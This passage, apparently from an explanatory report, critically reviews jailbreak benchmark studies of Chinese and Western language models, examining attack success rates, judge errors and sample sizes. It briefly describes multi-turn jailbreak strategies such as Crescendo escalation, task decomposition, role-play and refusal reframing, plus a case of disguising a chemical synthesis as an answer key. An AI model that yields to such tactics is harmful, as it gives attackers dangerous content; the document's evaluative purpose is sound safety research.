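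The success rate also depends on the attack. In the companion paper, it ranges from 6% to 56% against o1-preview, depending on which substitute models the team used to develop the prompts. Cisco's post reported 26%, which matches none of the paper's figures for that model, and neither publication explains the difference. If the rate were 56%, the gap between R1 and o1-preview would shrink from 74 points to 44, which is still far too large to be chance.

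The choice of attack can change which model looks weaker. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran seven attacks and found that DeepSeek's models were somewhat resistant to automated searches for a jailbreak but more vulnerable to prompts written by hand. They tested smaller models derived from R1, so their results may not carry over to R1 itself. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cisco later attacked 15 closed American models with single messages and then with whole conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Single messages succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, and conversations 7.9% to 88.3%.

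### The settings

Cisco says it ran the target models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next word is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable word, so it gives nearly the same answer every time and others can repeat the test.

It's doubtful that all six models ran at temperature 0. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its o1 models at 1, according to documentation quoted in a developer forum thread, *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*. DeepSeek uses 0.6 when it evaluates models that reason at length, because their answers become repetitive at 0. But the mismatch probably didn't favour o1-preview. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, a higher temperature barely changed the success rate of a single attempt until the highest settings, but it raised the chance that at least one of 49 attempts would succeed. The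 extra randomness should therefore have helped the attacker, yet o1-preview still had the lowest attack success rate.

Testers must also decide how much of each answer to collect. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice could change an attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and called comparisons between papers that used different lengths "effectively meaningless". R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a 512-token limit could cut it off before it gives the answer. Cisco doesn't state what limit it used.

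The safeguards around the models differed too. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter for it, while the closed models kept whatever moderation their developers applied. Cisco doesn't say whether it used DeepSeek's own service or another copy of R1.

DeepSeek filters its own service with a risk control system that first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, the system sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, which reviews it against written safety standards and can have the answer withdrawn. DeepSeek combined 2,232 jailbreak templates with its own test questions and found that R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without this system and 4.3% with it. The filtered service also rejected 87.3% of the questions. On the same test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 30.4% of the time and o1 12.1%, both with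 their developers' filters in place.

### The judge

A program usually decides which of the thousands of answers are harmful. Cisco used automatic refusal detection with human checks. In the companion paper, the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognize harmful answers, screened the responses, and the team then checked every apparent jailbreak by hand. The manual check should have removed most false alarms, but it wouldn't have found harmful answers the classifier missed. The other models' scores may therefore be slightly too low, but R1's can't be, because it was already at the maximum.

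*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The other three judges, all small general-purpose models, caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. When Gao put a polite refusal in front of harmful text and changed nothing else, these three judges reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao did not adjust their instructions, so better wording might have improved their results.

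Judges can also create a gap between two equally safe models. Chouldechova and colleagues express this with a formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On model A, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. In one reported case, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

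*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive check of automated judges against human labels. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on answers from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models under attack and found that automated judges were on average barely better than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma one. These numbers probably understate accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals.

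Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that gives only harmless answers still has about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in 240 independent attempts. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack that relied on sampling many answers had the highest raw success rate against a small Gemma model, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. This is why the manual checks in the Cisco test matter so much.

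Researchers also disagree about what a judge should look for. *JailMeter* (2026) lists some studies that score toxicity, some that score harmfulness and some that apply OpenAI's usage policy. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from tests on small models that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

R1's visible reasoning also complicates the measurement. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench run, R1 without the filter scored 35 for safety when the judge read the reasoning together with the answer, and 58 when it read the answer alone. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of o1-preview, so a tester who counts everything on the screen judges more text from R1 than from o1-preview. That may be the right choice, since dangerous instructions are just as usable in the reasoning, but the tester should say so, and Cisco didn't.

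### "Twelve times more likely"

Reports on DeepSeek often give the ratio between two models' rates instead of the rates themselves. The security company Enkrypt AI found that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from o3-mini.

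A ratio alone doesn't show how often either model complied. One model could be "12 times" as likely to comply as another because it complied with 96% of requests and the other with 8%, or because the rates were 12% and 1%. In the second case, both models refuse most requests, and their compliance rates differ by 11 percentage points.

The ratio is also unstable when the lower rate is small. If a tester sends 100 requests to each of two models and gets 12 harmful answers from one and 1 from the other, the ratio is 12. One more harmful answer from the safer model would cut the ratio to 6, and one fewer would make it infinite. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 100 is about 0.2% to 5.4%, so even if the 12% were exact, the true ratio could be anything from about 2 to more than 60.

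The choice of baseline also limits the ratio. Llama gave way 96% of the time, so R1 could be at most about 1.04 times as easy to jailbreak. Compared with o1-preview, the same R1 result is 3.8 times as high using the rate from Cisco's post and 1.8 times as high using the rate from the companion paper. The number of attempts can also change the ratio, which fell from 4 to 1.3 over 30 attempts in the earlier example. A reader needs both rates, the number of requests and the number of attempts to interpret a ratio.

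### Did cheap training make R1 unsafe?

To explain R1's score, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's "claimed cost-efficient training methods" may have "compromised its safety mechanisms". It listed three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers; chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in steps; and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output.

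The test can't show that the cost or method of R1's training made it easier to attack, because the six models came from five developers and differed in size, data, safety training and filters. The scores don't fit that explanation very well either. The most resistant model, o1-preview, also reasons in steps, while Llama 3.1 405B is not a reasoning model and had a 96% attack success rate. According to Cisco, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from the large R1, which could not have weakened R1 itself. OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* that many kinds of attack, though not all, succeeded less often when o1-preview and o1-mini had more time to think.

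A better design compares a model with a close relative that did not get the training in question. DeepSeek published such a comparison of V3 and R1, which were built from the same base model but trained differently afterwards. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbreak attempts and R1 to 85.9%.

Outside researchers saw the same drop. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), V3 answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about risky content correctly, while R1 answered 71% correctly. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a similar effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose existing safety training weakened after further training on reasoning problems with no safety examples.

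So Cisco was probably right that something in R1's later training left it with weak refusals. But cost doesn't explain the difference between V3 and R1, which share an inexpensive base. Reasoning training doesn't necessarily weaken refusals, either. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models with 96 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 39.6% of the time against the updated R1 of May 2025 and 66.7% against the V3 version from that spring. Against a later model, V3.1, they succeeded 25.0% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 34.4% with it off, though a gap of nine prompts could be chance.

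A simpler explanation, close to Hartford's, is that DeepSeek did little safety training on the original R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reaches this conclusion, and a reader made the same point in a comment on Cisco's post. The reader objected to the word "compromised" because it implies that DeepSeek's methods had damaged safeguards that the company may never have put much effort into building.

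## One set of attacks on eight open-weight models

Cisco's January 2025 test compared R1 with only one other open-weight model. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, published in November 2025, the company's researchers ran the same suite of attacks on eight open-weight models. Three came from Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and five from Western ones (Mistral, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google). Because all eight are open-weight, openness can't explain a difference between the two groups.

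### The attacks

For the single-turn test, the researchers drew 1,024 prompts at random from Cisco's private collection and sent each one to every model once, with no follow-up. They left repeated attempts with the same prompt to future work. The sample included 65 prompts related to malicious code and 21 that used what Cisco calls complex jailbreaks, which layer several disguises or lead the model through a misleading chain of reasoning. The ASR here is the share of prompts that worked, so it isn't comparable with the rates from Cisco's R1 test, which allowed repeated attempts.

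The multi-turn test started from 96 malicious goals, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by 2025, acted as the attacker. It adapted each message to the tested model's last reply, and the conversations averaged five to ten turns. It tried five strategies on each goal:

- Crescendo opens with harmless questions and escalates a little at a time.
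- Information decomposition and reassembly splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts and later combines the answers.
- Role-play gives the model a character who would not refuse.
- Contextual ambiguity keeps the purpose of the request vague.
- Refusal reframe responds to a refusal by presenting the same request differently, for example as research or fiction.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the judge, and decided whether each conversation had achieved its goal.

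### The results

The table adds each model's release date and approximate number of parameters, or weights, to Cisco's success rates.

| Model | Origin | Release | Parameters | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | July 2024 | 123 billion | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | December 2024 | 70 billion | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | April 2025 | 32 billion | 12.70% | 86.18% |
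| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 671 billion | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | US | December 2024 | 14 billion | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | July 2025 | 106 billion | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | August 2025 | 21 billion | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | US | March 2025 | 1 billion | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Attacks on every model succeeded more often over a conversation than in a single message. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. A French model did worst on both tests. The attack success rates for Llama and Qwen3 were less than a percentage point apart in conversation, and Llama did worse than Qwen3 on single messages.

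Cisco notes that its result for gpt-oss-20b is roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98.2% of the time. Those refusal rates would correspond to an attack success rate of about 2% to 4%, compared with the 6.35% Cisco measured for single messages.

Averaging the published rates by origin gives, for single messages:

Chinese: (12.70 + 18.07 + 7.42) ÷ 3 = 12.7%

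Western: (21.97 + 16.70 + 6.35 + 6.35 + 15.33) ÷ 5 = 13.3%

For conversations:

Chinese: (86.18 + 79.65 + 48.36) ÷ 3 = 71.4%

Western: (92.78 + 87.02 + 54.20 + 39.66 + 25.86) ÷ 5 = 59.9%

The two groups performed almost the same on single messages. The Chinese models did 11.5 points worse in conversation, but with so few models, that gap depends heavily on which ones are in each group.

| Western models included | Western multi-turn average | Chinese average minus Western |
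|---|---|---|
| All five | 59.9% | 11.5 points |
| Without Gemma 3 1B | 68.4% | 3.0 points |
| Without Mistral Large 2 (American models only) | 51.7% | 19.7 points |

Leaving out GLM-4.5-Air would instead raise the Chinese average to 82.9% and widen the gap to 23 points.

The differences within each group are much larger than the difference between them. Multi-turn ASR spans 38 percentage points among the Chinese models, from GLM-4.5-Air to Qwen3, and 67 among the Western ones, from Gemma to Mistral. On each test, single-turn and multi-turn, the Chinese model had the higher ASR in eight of the 15 possible pairings of a Chinese model with a Western one. Chance could also produce a gap this large between the groups. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight models, 18 (about one in three) give a multi-turn average at least as high as that of the three Chinese models.

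This test therefore gives little evidence that Chinese open-weight models as a group are easier to jailbreak than Western ones. It doesn't show that the groups are equal either, because eight models are too few to detect a moderate difference. Comparing just one model from each group could support almost any conclusion about Chinese models, depending on the pair chosen. DeepSeek V3.1 did 40 points worse than gpt-oss, while GLM-4.5-Air did 39 points better than Llama.

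### Age and size

The Western models are older on average. Three of the five date from 2024, while all the Chinese ones came out between April and August 2025. Cisco tested Llama 3.3, although Meta had released Llama 4 in April 2025. If developers improve their refusal training over time, this age gap makes the Chinese models look better than they would against Western models of the same age. Attacks in conversation succeeded 32.8% of the time on average against Gemma and gpt-oss, the only Western models from 2025, almost 39 points below the Chinese average.

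That comparison also has a problem, because both of those Western models are smaller than any of the Chinese ones. Gemma 3 1B has about a billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. A multi-turn attack works only if the model can follow a long conversation and then produce something that achieves the attacker's goal. A very small model may fail because it loses track of the conversation, and a judge who looks only at the outcome will count that failure as safe behavior.

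Gemma's two scores fit this explanation. It was easier to jailbreak with single messages than Qwen3 or GLM-4.5-Air, which would be odd if its low multi-turn rate reflected careful safety work. The security company CalypsoAI also reports a trend of smaller models being more resilient. It found that GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, was the most secure of the three.

A later Cisco test of closed models points the same way. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, but only about 12% of the time against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. The order seems to reverse for single-turn attacks, with a success rate of 2.7% against GPT-5.4 and an estimated 9.6% against both Mini and Nano. The estimates are calculated from the multi-turn results and Cisco's public leaderboard, which scores each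 model by averaging its single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* lists scores of 89.1 for Mini and 88.9 for Nano. The calculation assumes that the leaderboard and the report use the same measurements, which seems likely because the leaderboard scores Shvartsman quotes for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 match the report's.

This is a good reason to look at the averages without Gemma, though it doesn't make 68.4% the true Western figure. Size may affect the other models too, and matching them by size gives contradictory results. The Western model closest in size to Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, did 46.5 points better than it, while the one closest to GLM-4.5-Air, Mistral Large 2, did 44.4 points worse. The Cisco team lists testing different sizes from the same family, such as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as future work. Until someone does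 that across several families, this test can't separate the effect of size from that of age or safety training.

### Developers' priorities or country?

The Cisco researchers attribute the differences mainly to what each developer was trying to build. In their account, Google aimed for safety, while Mistral, Meta and Alibaba shipped capable models and expected the companies deploying them to add their own protection. They cite Meta's statement that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". They suggest that Alibaba trained Qwen to be broadly helpful, which attackers can exploit by presenting a request as research or fiction. Their blog post says that "model provenance", or where a model comes from, may also be a factor.

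This explanation can be tested with other information in the post. According to Cisco, two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one Western developer, Mistral, "did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports", whereas Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning. Z.ai published safety benchmark results and admitted "room for improvement". The following table gives average multi-turn rates by origin and by whether the developer discussed safety.

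| Developer's technical report | Chinese models | Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses safety | 48.4% (GLM-4.5-Air) | 51.7% (Llama, Phi-4, gpt-oss, Gemma) |
| Does not, according to Cisco | 82.9% (Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1) | 92.8% (Mistral) |

Models from the silent developers averaged 86.2%, and the others 51.0%. That 35-point gap is three times the gap between Chinese and Western models. Within each group, the Chinese models have the lower average. They do worse overall because two of the three Chinese developers are silent, compared with one of the five Western ones. Z.ai and Mistral, the two developers that break the national pattern, both have the results one would expect from their attitude to safety.

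This only weakly favours the Cisco team's explanation. Two of the four cells contain a single model, and Llama contradicts the pattern because Meta discussed safety, yet Llama had the second-highest multi-turn rate of the eight. Cisco says this is because Meta leaves further protection to its customers, but the researchers had the scores when they read the documentation, and an explanation chosen after the result can fit almost any score. A fairer test would rate each developer's safety work from its documents before running the attacks.

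Alibaba and DeepSeek have also said more about safety than Cisco implies. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the company labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for several qualities, including safety, to help filter them. The mention is brief and doesn't cover teaching the model to refuse. For DeepSeek, Cisco relied on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which came out eight months before the V3.1 model it tested. DeepSeek did discuss safety in the R1 paper, which reported R1's high jailbreak rates. Omissions from one report are a rough guide to how much refusal training a company did.

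Google's results also fit the explanation poorly. Its Gemma had the lowest multi-turn rate of the eight open-weight models, but its closed Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest of the 15 models in Cisco's later test. If a developer's priorities were the main cause, Google's flagship should benefit from them at least as much as its smallest open model. The two tests differ too much to compare the rates directly, and Google may have treated the two models differently, but Gemma's small size explains the contrast at least as well as Google's attitude to safety.

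Country may be a poor way to sort models. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports further Cisco research which found that a country-of-origin label can hide which earlier models a model builds on and the behaviour it inherited from them.

### Doubts about the scores

The most serious doubt is about the judge, because GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The researchers call this objective, but automation guarantees only that the same program scored every conversation. Judging errors that vary from model to model, as in the earlier worked example, could produce the whole 11.5-point gap between the Chinese and Western averages here, but they could hardly explain all of the gap between Gemma's 26% and Mistral's 93%.

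It's also unclear how many conversations each multi-turn score is based on. The researchers say that they held 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 goals with five strategies each would make 480 for a single model and 3,840 for all eight. If the models shared 499 conversations, each had about 62, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If each model had its own 499, the margin would be about 4 points. None of the eight rates matches a whole number of successes out of 480 or 499, so the number of scored attempts may have varied by model. The sample size for the single-turn rates is clearer, since every rate matches a whole number of successes out of 1,024.

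The researchers accessed the models through API endpoints or ran them locally. If a hosting company applied a filter to one model and not another, the filtered model would have looked safer than its weights are.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It tested the models with AI Validation, part of its AI Defense product, and the paper recommends the kind of third-party guardrails that Cisco sells. This gives Cisco a reason to make all unprotected models look weak, but no obvious reason to make Chinese models look weaker than Western ones. Mistral had the worst scores in this test.

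### Fifteen closed models in May 2026

In May 2026 Conley and Chang, who both worked on the November paper, published the test of closed models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, about 466 per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
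|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn ASR by 45 points, about four times the gap between the Chinese and Western averages in the November test. Qwen3 also has an optional thinking mode, so a comparison involving it should state which mode the tester used.

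"The pattern we documented in open models holds in closed ones," the researchers wrote, as quoted by CFO Dive. Attacks on most of the closed models did succeed more often in multi-turn conversations than with single messages. But for Amazon's three Nova models, the multi-turn success rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower than the single-turn rates. None of the eight open-weight models had a lower multi-turn rate.

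The median multi-turn ASR was 16.2% for the closed models and 66.9% for the open-weight ones, but this gap isn't a reliable measure of how much safer the closed models are, because the two studies used different attacks and counted success differently. In November the researchers chose single-turn prompts at random from Cisco's collection, while in 2026 they deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The 2026 rates are per attack, with about 4.8 attacks to a conversation, whereas the November rates are per conversation. Conley and Chang also don't describe how much of the labelling people did and how much software did, and they caution against reading the rates as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate". A 20-point difference between a model in one study and a model in the other could come entirely from these differences in method.

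The closed models' results are still relevant to the charge of a double standard, because they show that a Western model with closed weights doesn't necessarily resist attacks. All 15 models in a single test were American, and the highest multi-turn rate was 11 times the lowest.

Cisco's leaderboard compares open and closed models better than the two reports do, because it tests both with the same attacks. When it opened in March 2026, Anthropic held eight of the top ten places and OpenAI the other two, according to *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026). Two small Mistral models came last. The rest of the bottom ten included models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but also from the Canadian company Cohere and from xAI. Cisco tests the models without adding guardrails, but warns that some cloud providers apply filters that customers can't switch off, so a model's rank may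 depend partly on the company that hosts it.

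## Same-attack tests that include Kimi, Llama 4 and Nemotron

Cisco's test of eight open-weight models found bigger differences between developers than between China and the West. It did not include Moonshot's Kimi, Meta's Llama 4 or Nvidia's Nemotron, and its results may depend heavily on Cisco's choice of attacks and judge. Teams in China, the United States, Qatar and elsewhere have also each run one set of attacks on both Chinese and Western models.

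### Two versions of Kimi

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 Chinese and American models. Most of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One part of the benchmark, with results for 18 models, covers privacy violations, crime, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content. The researchers sent the requests undisguised, then repeated them with five jailbreak methods. A language model judged the responses.

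Each published rate is the share of attempts that worked. The gaps between the rates imply 50 requests per category, or 300 direct requests and 1,500 jailbreak attempts per model. The table lists all nine open-weight models and two closed ones. Its last column comes from a separate set of science questions.

| Model | Developer | Direct ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Jailbreak ASR, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
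| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 3.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 0.7% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.3% | 9.6% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1.3% | 18.0% | 37.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 1.3% | 30.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 11.7% | 45.3% | 55.3% |
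| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | Anthropic | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Google | 4.3% | 33.1% | 51.8% |

The seven Chinese open-weight models average 12.8% under jailbreaks, and the two Llama models average 17.4%. The Chinese models have no obvious disadvantage here, but two models from one company are too few to show that Western open-weight models are weaker.

Versions from the same developer differ more than the two national averages do. Kimi's rate fell from 18.0% for K2 to 0.7% for K2.5, while Llama's rose from 4.3% for Llama 3.3 to 30.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, which is tuned for long reasoning, yielded to attacks nearly five times as often as the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues suspect that heavy specialisation in reasoning crowded out safety training. A headline about "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" that omits the version could therefore be badly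 wrong.

Openness made a modest difference in this test. The median rate was 8.8% for the nine open-weight models and 3.5% for the nine closed ones. The three Chinese closed models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and two from the Doubao series, averaged 6.5%, and the six American closed models averaged 6.8%.

The ranking changes on the science questions. Llama 3.3 was among the better open-weight models on everyday harms but second worst of 13 on science, just ahead of DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale. Oddly, all 13 models had rates between 23% and 29% on science without any jailbreak, including Claude, which fell to under 2% once the jailbreaks were added. Such similar rates across such different models probably reflect the questions or the judge more than the models. A jailbreak's strange wording may also lead a well-trained model to refuse a question it would have answered if asked plainly.

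The July 2025 update of Qwen3 also shows how fast a model can change. According to *FlagEval Findings Report*, 96 jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original Qwen3-235B 56% of the time with its thinking mode off and 64% with it on. Against the July versions, the rates were 12.5% and 17.7%. None of the prompts succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at any of its three reasoning settings.

That is the clearest case here of an American open-weight model resisting identical attacks better than Chinese ones, and a gap of 12 or more prompts out of 96 is too large to be chance. But gpt-oss was among the more resistant models in Cisco's test, where Mistral and Llama did far worse, so OpenAI's results are weak evidence about other Western developers.

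### Fixed prompts and an attacker that adapts

The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned a firm called Superagent to compare three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Yucesoy and Erdogan (2026) published the results in July 2026 in *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

It has two halves. In the first, Superagent ran established public benchmarks, including HarmBench and a set of ready-made jailbreaks. In the second, another model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, generated attacks and revised them based on the target's responses. Each half averages scores out of 100 in five areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting instructions hidden in documents, protecting secrets and staying faithful to a source text. Higher scores are safer.

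| Model | Standard benchmarks | Adaptive attack | Confirmed failures / attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 / 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 / 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 / 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 / 63 |

On the standard benchmarks, a Chinese model and an American one scored about the same as Claude, and only DeepSeek fell behind. It refused 70.5% of the HarmBench requests, while the others refused 96% to 99%. One explanation for the near-perfect scores is that developers have trained against these public prompts. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model is safe or was just trained on the test.

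All three open-weight models lost 35 to 44 points under adaptive attack, and Claude lost five. The adaptive score for each subject comes from a simple formula:

score = 100 × (1 − confirmed failures ÷ attacks tried)

Kimi failed 5 of 12 jailbreaks, so it scored 58.3. Each score is based on only about 12 attacks, so one more failure would have lowered Kimi's by eight points. The 95% interval for its failure rate is about 19% to 68%, and Nemotron's, with 2 failures in 12, is 5% to 45%, so their true rates could easily be equal. Combining all five subjects doesn't show a clear difference between them either, since a gap like that between 27 of 64 and 31 of 63 would often arise by chance. Claude failed 6 of 60, clearly fewer than any open-weight model.

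The five-subject average also includes failures that don't involve misuse. For example, a model loses points for repeating a false figure planted in an encyclopedia entry. On harmful requests and jailbreaks alone, Kimi failed 11 of 24 attacks, Nemotron 10, DeepSeek 18 and Claude 2. This reverses the order of Kimi and Nemotron in the five-subject average, but they differ by only one attack.

In the adaptive half, Superagent also inspected each model's written reasoning, or trace. It counted a failure if the model worked through the dangerous material there, even if it then refused in its answer. Against Nemotron, for example, the attacker presented a forbidden chemical synthesis as an answer key to grade. Nemotron set out the synthesis in its reasoning and then declined in its answer, which the standard benchmarks would record as a refusal.

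The comparison with Claude depends on how much of its reasoning Anthropic's service returned. Yucesoy and Erdogan don't say whether that was the full trace or a condensed one. They also don't separately count failures that appeared only in the trace, so it's impossible to compare the four models on their visible answers alone.

Superagent tested Claude through Anthropic's service, which includes the company's safeguards, and tested the open-weight models with little or no added protection. Yucesoy and Erdogan suggest that these safeguards explain most of the gap, but note that they did not measure its cause. They also disclose that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, the best-scoring model, helped conduct and write the study. However, Superagent counted a failure only if it recurred in a second run and survived an attempt to dismiss it as a false alarm.

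A larger test with fixed attacks also found no national divide. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight open-weight models that completed the test. Four are Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and the small Qwen2.5-7B) and four are American (gpt-oss-120b, two Gemma models and one from Liquid AI). MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, selected models by their downloads over the previous month, without regard to nationality, and took no more than one per developer in each of two size classes. It could choose only from one hosting company's catalogue, and neither Llama nor Mistral is on the final list.

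The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, first undisguised and then with a range of single-message jailbreaks. The difference between the two rates of unsafe answers is what they call the resilience gap:

resilience gap = unsafe answers under attack − unsafe answers without attack

Under attack, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three small models and roughly zero for the five large ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and the larger Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and gpt-oss rose by 3.3 points. The increase tracked model size more closely than country, although Maple and colleagues call the finding tentative because they tested so few models. The small Qwen model was also at a disadvantage because the team had used it when choosing and building the attacks.

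A gap near zero doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model may refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak, or may fail to understand the disguised request, and a model that was already unsafe has less room to get worse. The judge also makes mistakes. On 859 answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because even a model that never gave a harmful answer would then have a measured rate of harmful answers of 37.9%, twice the reported average. The judge presumably did much better on plain refusals than on the labelled answers, but how much better is unknown.

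### Results without a Western open-weight model

A comparison can include many Chinese models and still reveal nothing about the charge of a double standard. In November 2025 Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for managing AI risk, attacked Chinese open-weight models with about 300 prompts per model. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, a column for TechRepublic, reports the share of jailbreaks each model resisted:

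| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic (closed) | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (closed) | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, matched Claude and beat GPT-4.5, so a model could be both Chinese and open-weight and still score well. Two Alibaba models scored 52 points apart. Both Western models in the results are closed, though, and Llama or Mistral might have scored anywhere from 30% to 100%. Kerravala also recommends Holistic AI's platform to readers who want to use these models, so the column is partly an advertisement.

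Kimi K2 resisted 42% of Holistic AI's jailbreaks, so 58% worked, compared with 18% in the Beijing test. Both teams appear to have used the September 2025 release, so most of the 40-point difference must come from the attacks, the judge or the way the model was hosted.

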